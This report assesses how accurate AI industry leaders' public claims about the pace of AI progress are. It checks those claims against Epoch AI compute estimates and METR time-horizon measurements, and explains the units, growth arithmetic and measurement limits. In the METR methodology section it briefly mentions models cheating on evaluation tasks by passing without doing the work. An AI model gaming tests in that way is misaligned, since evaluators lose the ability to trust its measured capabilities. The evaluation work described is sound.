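# How Accurate Are AI Industry Leaders' Public Claims About the Rate of AI Progress?

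## What do AI leaders claim, and what makes a claim checkable?

The executives who run the largest AI companies often talk publicly about how fast AI is improving, in interviews, essays, product launches and social media posts. Much of what they describe, such as data centers, internal tools and unreleased models, is not visible to the public. Barfield (2025) noted in *Startups and academics clash* that their predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware. Many academic researchers regard the same predictions as marketing. Both views might be right about different statements. To find out, we have to examine each statement separately, and some cannot be checked at all.

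Eight executives are among the most quoted. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells the chatbot ChatGPT and access to its GPT models. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the Claude models. Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind, maker of Google's Gemini models, until August 2026. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), he then became the unit's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, merged with the rocket company SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which earns its money from advertising and spends a good deal of it on AI. Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, which rents out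 computing power and sells the assistant Copilot, and Mustafa Suleyman heads its Microsoft AI division. In an interview published in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman said that for companies to coordinate on safety would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about amounts of computing power. Suleyman (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* that since 2010 "training compute for frontier AI models has grown by 1 trillion-fold".

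Other claims are about what a model can already do. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said using it was like talking to a "PhD-level expert" in any subject.

Leaders also give figures for how much of their own company's work AI does. At a Meta conference in April 2025, Nadella said that perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories was "written by software."

Finally, dated forecasts have a deadline and an outcome that other people can observe. On 31 August 2026, Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", which excludes physical work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, reproduced the post in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

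The available evidence depends on the type of claim. Outsiders can estimate computing power from chip sales and the size of data centers, and they can test a released model. But nobody outside Microsoft can count the lines of code in its private repositories. People have to wait until a forecast's deadline to judge it, though they can ask earlier whether events are on course.

Speakers often combine these kinds of claim. In April 2024 Musk said that the AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold a year, and used this to support a prediction of AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In his essay, Suleyman similarly goes from the trillion-fold growth to a further thousandfold by the end of 2028, and from there to AI agents at nearly human level. The conclusion about intelligence could be wrong even if the hardware arithmetic is sound, so it is better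 to grade the two separately.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Suleyman pictures a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. People use nearly the same abbreviation for a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP *per second*. By Suleyman's figures, Nvidia's H100 chip reaches 989 trillion FLOP per second.

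Training is the stage in which a company runs data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that this takes. The research institute Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, from 2023, in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. For Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶. Such numbers are hard to feel. One H100 working at full speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 of them would need about twelve days. (Real runs take longer, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.)

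A frontier model is one that, at its release, is among the most capable or among those trained with the most computing power. Epoch AI uses a narrower definition that includes only models in the top ten by training compute on the day they came out. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 by either definition, but a model of that size released today would not be.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods, since researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a company uses ten times as many FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as before, its effective compute has risen thirtyfold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes effective compute as the number of FLOP that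 would have been needed if algorithms had not improved.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Such scores measure performance on the benchmark tasks. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real work. The claim "It scored 90% on a law exam" is therefore much easier to confirm than "it can do a lawyer's job".

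### Growth rates and doubling times

Some people express growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. The two are interchangeable. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is 0.693. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, supplies two cases worth remembering. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The logarithm of 5 is 1.609, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916, and the same sum gives about 9 months.

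A doubling time of *T* months means growth by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*T* per year. With only two measurements, the yearly growth factor is the later measurement divided by the earlier one, raised to the power of 1 over the number of years between them. GPT-4 used about 67 times the compute of GPT-3 and came out 2.8 years later, so compute grew by 67 to the power 1/2.8, or about 4.5×, a year.

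This is worth doing whenever an executive gives a rate aloud, because small changes in wording can mean large changes in the rate. In April 2024, Musk said that AI hardware was growing by a factor of 10 every year, if not every six to nine months. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. Tenfold every nine months is about 22× a year, and tenfold every six months is 100× a year, so his remark covers annual growth anywhere from 10× to 100×.

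### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

A checkable claim needs a quantity, the population it covers, a start and end date, a threshold that separates true from false, and a source of data.

The quantity in a forecast can be ambiguous even when the forecast gives a number. Suleyman predicts "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028. Earlier in the same essay, he explains effective compute as the number of calculations a computer can actually run during a training job, allowing for the time chips spend idle. Epoch AI's definition also counts better algorithms. Suleyman writes that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which comes to a factor of about 23 over three years. Hardware would therefore have to supply only a factor of about 44 under Epoch AI's definition, but the full 1000 under Suleyman's.

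The claim also lacks a start date. A thousandfold increase by the end of 2028 is 10× a year if counted from the end of 2025, or about 12.5× a year if counted from the essay's publication in April 2026.

The choice of which models to count affects the growth rate more than most listeners would guess. The table lists growth rates that Epoch AI has published for different groups of models and periods, with one row for chips. The doubling times and five-year totals follow from these rates.

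| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, all notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 1,200× |
| Training compute, frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months | 4,200× |
| Training compute, frontier models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 1,300× |
| Training compute, notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months | 77,000× |
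| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 3,100× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 98× |

"Notable" models are ones that researchers cite heavily, that set a record, that have historical importance or that many people use. An executive who wanted an impressive number could truthfully pick 9.5×. Epoch AI attributes that figure to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field. Their growth slowed to about 5× once they reached the frontier, around 2020. If a speaker says only that "AI compute" is growing, listeners can't tell which row of the table the speaker means.

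Claims about intelligence are usually hard to check because their threshold is unclear. Barfield quotes Altman, who wrote in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Amodei, who has said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, but speakers draw the line in different places. Verbs like "could" add another difficulty, because a claim that something "could" happen by 2026 is not refuted if 2026 ends without it. A stated probability would help, because one can collect many such forecasts and see whether things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

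Without a threshold, it can be impossible to tell whether a speaker has changed position. Fortune reported that in September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that within "another couple of years" it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries beyond human reach, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. A year later, in a remark that Marcus reproduces, Altman said that a short-term path to superintelligence had not seemed likely the year before. Whether the two statements conflict depends on what "short-term" and "superintelligence" mean, and Altman defined neither. Suleyman's statements about white-collar work raise a similar problem. In June 2026 he said that AI would automate mundane tasks within 18 months without taking over white-collar jobs, which Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, presented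 as a reversal. Automating some of the tasks in a job is a far lower bar than replacing the person who does it.

The last requirement is data that someone other than the speaker can inspect. Epoch AI publishes estimates of computing power, and METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. But usually only the company itself has records of what share of its code AI writes.

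A claim can include numbers and still be too vague to check. In the *Die Welt* interview, Altman said he could "easily imagine a world" in which AI does "30% to 40% of the tasks that happen in the economy today" in the "not very distant future". Tasks have no natural unit, and the share would differ if one counted them by number, by hours or by wages. Altman did not specify which country's economy he meant, set a deadline or name any data that would settle the matter. He also left unclear whether AI has done a task if it writes a draft and a person finishes it. Finally, imagining a world is not quite the same as predicting it.

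Epoch AI's claim that training compute grows 5× a year is specific enough to check, whether or not it is true. It covers total FLOP per training run for frontier language models, defined as the five largest at any time, from 2020 to the latest update. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4× to 6×, so a careful recount that found 2× or 10× would show the figure to be wrong. The data are Epoch AI's own estimates for individual models, and others can dispute each one. Suleyman's trillion-fold claim is almost as checkable, since it gives a start, an end and a FLOP figure for each.

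### Several ways of being right

A checkable claim can still be hard to mark simply right or wrong. Suppose an executive says that some quantity grows tenfold a year, but it actually grows fivefold. The executive is right about the direction, and anyone who had expected no growth would have learned something. But the size is wrong, and the error compounds. After three years, the quantity has grown by a factor of 125 instead of the 1,000 the executive expected. Getting the direction right also shows little foresight when a trend is already well known.

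A forecast can give a date that is too early or too late. If a leader promises that AI will reach a milestone in 2025 and it does so in 2027, the leader was right about the event but wrong about the date, which matters to a business that hired or fired people because of the promise. If the forecast was 2030 and the milestone arrives in 2025, the date was also wrong, this time because the forecaster was too cautious. A forecast that something will happen "by 2030" doesn't reveal this second error, since it counts as correct however early the thing happens.

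Fair wording is a separate requirement, because a true number can leave a false impression. If AI wrote 30% of the lines in a company's code, many listeners would think it did 30% of the engineers' work, though engineers also design, test and discuss what to build. People who repeat claims need to word them fairly too. Marcus writes that Altman said GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could, which is a larger claim than saying that talking to it is like talking to an expert. *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (Free Press Journal, 2026) attached a list of professions, from law to accounting, to Musk's August post, but the list came from someone else's summary on X. Three weeks later, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported a new version of the forecast from Musk, which covered all fields and gave AI until the end of 2027 or 2028. Anyone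 grading Musk in 2028 will need to judge the two forecasts separately, since the first could come true and the second not.

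## Which independent records can the claims be checked against?

Two nonprofits, Epoch AI and METR, publish most of the numbers that outsiders use to check AI companies' claims. Both have to work without information the companies keep private, so their figures have errors, some of them large.

### Estimating training compute

If a company publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that number. For other models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods.

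When Epoch AI knows enough about a model, it prefers to count the arithmetic. A language model consists of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a parameter costs about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

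Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.

Google researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They used 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculated layer by layer that predictions took about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. Tripling that to include the corrections, then multiplying by 7.5 billion, gives 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula gives a higher figure, 9.6 × 10¹⁸, because it counts all 213 million of the model's parameters, including about 62 million in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic.

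Outsiders rarely know the parameter count of a leading commercial model, but they may know something about the hardware. In that case Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, by the chips' top speed and by their utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that they reach in practice. In large training runs this is usually 30% to 50%. For example, OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one V100 (an older Nvidia chip) for 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second in the number format that Epoch AI assumed. With 30% utilisation,

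2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

If the true utilisation was 50%, the answer rises to 1.35 × 10²².

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute and finds the compute that would normally produce the score. These estimates assume that more compute leads to better scores, so they can't be used to study whether it does, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from that analysis.

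Epoch AI labels each estimate of training compute by its margin of error at 90% confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4's estimate is labeled "Speculative" because its training time and hardware are known only from secondhand reports. The estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a range of about 6 × 10²³ (twice the figure for GPT-3) to 6 × 10²⁶ (more than the figure for Grok 4).

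A growth rate calculated from only two models depends heavily on the compute estimate for each. The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply growth of 4.5× a year, but the uncertainty in the GPT-4 estimate allows anything from 1.3× to 15×. The trend of 5× a year since 2020 is more reliable because it is based on many models, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They wouldn't cancel if Epoch AI were making the same mistake about many models, such as assuming that each new generation uses more compute than it does.

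In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025, is five times that limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more, since McCandlish had said only "most". But McCandlish said that the models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities.

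METR had tested Grok 4 by July 2025, and a year later Grok 4's training run was still the largest Epoch AI knew of. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, one of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have existed by then. The public data fit three possible explanations: Grok 4 was ahead of the trend, companies found better uses for their chips than a single huge run, or someone did a larger run and didn't disclose it.

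Slower growth in training compute would not necessarily mean slower progress. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, used to take 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now also improve models by other means, such as generating artificial training data or training a model on another model's outputs, so pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

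### Chips, prices and capability scores

Epoch AI bases its chip figures on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By January 2026, the world's total AI computing capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. The latest estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, dated 29 October 2026, is that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. That is down from roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

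Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, since a company can put more of its chips on one run and run them for longer. But that share can't go above 100%, and few companies would want to wait years for a model.

Chip prices provide a check on the compute trend. As of 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chip performance per dollar had grown 1.49× a year since 2023. If training compute grows 5× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much, spending has to grow by 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4×, a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. The two figures are close, although they cover different periods and probably share some data. The 1.49× is also an average over uneven growth, since performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

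A count of FLOP can also miss improvements in how chips handle particular tasks. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6×. An executive's claim that capacity is growing more than fourfold a year could therefore be true of running agents but not of raw computing power.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the overlap between benchmarks to compare models that were not all tested on the same ones. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. For models without this ability, the rate is 6 points a year. The index has no natural unit, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as good as one that scores 80, and nobody can convert 14 points into a number of jobs or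 discoveries.

In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. This was above the earlier trend for reasoning models and 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's score from September. At 14 points a year, two months would add only a little over 2 points. The jump may be the start of a faster trend, but two record scores from two companies are weak evidence for a rate.

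### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR begins by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can, and timing them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it is a four-hour task (the square root of 2 × 8). If there are no successful times, a researcher usually estimates the length.

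Next, each model attempts each task, usually six or eight times, with software that lets it use a computer. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR also searches the attempts for cheating, where a model finds a way to pass without doing the task.

METR then fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. The chance that a model succeeds at a task of length *t* is

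p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly where METR placed Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the model has an 82% chance at a one-hour task, 50% at a 12-hour task and 30% at a 48-hour task. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours, so one speaker could quote 12 hours and another 1.2 hours for the same model.

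METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend. In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure task difficulty, though people often take them to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

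The people timed were also new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who knows the project would usually be faster. Unlike most office work, the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

### Revisions and the ceiling

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimated growth therefore rose from 4.6× to 6.9× a year, mostly because METR had changed the test.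 *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions share 155 tasks, so they can't independently confirm each other.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The METR researcher who explained the correction then tried other reasonable choices, with these results for Claude Opus 4.6. (The last two rows apply METR's percentages for recent models to the 12-hour figure.)

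| Choice | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Ignore all failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |

The second row is a little absurd, because a model that never failed an easy task would be better than Opus 4.6 but would get a shorter horizon. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and move its midpoint towards longer tasks.

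Much of the remaining trouble comes from a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five were timed with people, and the other lengths are estimates. METR's researcher found that such estimates are usually within a factor of four of the true length, which is a wide margin for a task estimated to take two working days.

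Most of the alternative methods give a shorter 50% horizon, but that doesn't show that METR exaggerated what the models could do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, notes that the task set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can already solve most of the longest tasks in a test, the test may well understate its abilities.

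The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that changes every horizon by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate. But the growth rate would change if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

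It's also unclear whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. Models could move through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly without improving very much.

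On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The previous set of tasks could not measure performance on tasks anywhere near 40 hours long.

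Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

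Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between test tasks and real ones is enormous. Naam compared horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google released on tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against using METR's trend to predict how much of a real job AI can do. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

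### How independent the records are

Epoch AI depends on what companies choose to reveal. Its database includes only publicly known models, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, only 44 of which had a figure for training compute. Epoch AI's breakdown of what drives compute growth had estimates of utilisation, which the hardware method requires, for just 22 models. For data centers, outsiders can study satellite images and building permits, which are harder to hide. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026.

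The largest developers have become more secretive as their models have become more important. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training compute in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies know their models' training compute and could publish it right away. She quotes Altman saying that OpenAI wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ FLOP was a step toward transparency, but it gave only an upper limit for "most" models and no figure for any particular one.

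METR needs a company's permission to test a model before release, but not once it is on sale. Its staff is limited and each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, so some models go unmeasured. After its May 2026 update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A missing result therefore doesn't suggest that the company was hiding something, but it can leave a gap in the trend while people are arguing about it.

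Epoch AI also has financial ties to AI companies. It sells custom research and advice, and says on its website that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. A company that owns the questions has an advantage over its rivals even if it never trains on them, because it can see what kind of mathematics to prepare for. This is a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's FrontierMath scores from that time, but a much weaker reason to doubt Epoch AI's figures for chip sales, which anyone can compare with Nvidia's accounts.

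Epoch AI publishes its data for anyone to download, and METR releases its analysis code and data on individual attempts. So Fithian and ErnestScribbler could look for mistakes without permission from METR or an AI company, which no one can do with a chart that an executive shows on stage.

### Unreleased models and work inside the companies

No outside record covers models that companies have not released. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three such models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's own measure of overall ability. OpenAI had published a similar chart on 22 November with one unreleased model. Both companies showed pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The charts give outsiders more information than they had before, but outsiders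 cannot rerun the tests. Losses from two companies are also hard to compare unless both used the same text.

The companies' internal use of AI is almost as hard to see. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. This estimate doesn't show how much useful work the agents did, because a researcher can use an agent heavily and discard most of what it writes.

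The research speed-up, or how much faster a company does AI research by using AI, is the hardest to measure. METR came closest in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it unusual access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of documents they can't see.

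An experiment outside the companies would avoid this problem, and METR has tried one, timing software developers on tasks with and without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why the method stopped working. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Others had begun running AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer showed how much work they were getting done.

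## Are the claims about computing power right?

Claims about computing power are the easiest to check, because outsiders know far more about chips and data centers than about the work inside AI companies. The table converts five recent claims and an older one from OpenAI into annual growth rates and compares each with the closest independent figure.

| Claim | Growth per year it implies | Closest independent figure |
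|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2026: training compute rose a trillion-fold from 2010 to 2025 | 6.3× | 4.1× to 5.3× |
| Suleyman, 2026: another 1,000× in effective compute by the end of 2028 | 12.5× | 14×, if recent trends in compute and algorithms continue |
| Suleyman, 2023: models 1,000 times larger within three years | 10× | 2.9× |
| Musk, 2024: AI hardware coming online grows tenfold every six to twelve months | 10× to 100× | about 6× in 2023, 2.5× since 2024 |
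| Huang, 2025: AI advanced a million-fold in ten years | 4× | 4.1× for training runs, 1.6× for single chips |
| OpenAI, 2018: training compute doubles every 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 4× |

All of these speakers had the direction right. Where they got the size wrong, the reason is usually what they chose to compare.

### Where the count starts

Suleyman says computing power grew a trillion-fold, from 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010, the year he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, to over 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest models of 2025. His arithmetic is correct, and so is the upper figure. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's records is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

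The lower figure is the problem because it makes the growth a trillion-fold in 15 years, or 6.3× a year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the training compute of the most notable models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010, which would be only 1.6 billion-fold over 15 years. Even the 5.3× a year that Epoch AI found for frontier models would be 73 billion-fold, about a fourteenth of what Suleyman claimed.

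Epoch AI's database of AI models shows where the difference comes from. It has compute estimates for four neural networks from 2010. The table adds one from 2009 and shows the growth in compute from each of the five to Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth from there to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford network trained on graphics chips | June 2009 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 500 billion |
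| Six-layer reader of handwritten digits | March 2010 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 trillion |
| Montreal digit-recognition network | May 2010 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 trillion |
| Language model for speech recognition, smaller version | September 2010 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 150 billion |
| Language model for speech recognition, larger version | September 2010 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 8 billion |

Suleyman's figure of 10¹⁴ matches the compute used to train the six-layer digit reader, which four researchers in Switzerland trained on a gaming graphics card with about one cent's worth of computing. An H100 at top speed could repeat the training in an eighth of a second. But this was the smallest of the four networks, and Suleyman's sentence is about "frontier AI models". The largest 2010 network in the database used about 470 times as much compute. Measured from that network, training compute grew about 8 billion-fold, or 4.7×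 a year, which agrees with the fitted trends.

Oddly, the table also shows less total growth if the starting point is the Stanford network, nine months earlier. So few models are on record that the total depends mostly on which one is used as the starting point. "Several billion-fold" would have been a fair description and would hardly have weakened the essay.

The summary of Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) has a similar mismatch. It gives a ten-billion-fold increase in compute since 2010 and a doubling time of five to six months. Over twelve years, doubling every six months produces about a 17 million-fold increase, and doubling every five months produces about a 500 million-fold increase. To grow ten-billion-fold, compute would have to double every 4.3 months. The doubling time describes the trend across all the models, whereas the ten-billion figure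 presumably compares a small early model with the largest recent one.

The same work corrected an estimate that many other analyses had relied on. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold since 2012 and doubled every 3.4 months. Their estimate used only about 15 models. Epoch AI used roughly ten times as many and found a doubling time closer to six months. The OpenAI series ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from October 2017, which used about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is slightly more than GPT-3 used in 2020, so the record for training compute hardly rose for over two years. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in the summer of 2025 would have used about 100,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

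Part of Epoch AI's replacement did not last either. In 2022, Epoch AI thought the very largest models formed a separate group whose compute doubled about every ten months. It now estimates that compute for frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months.

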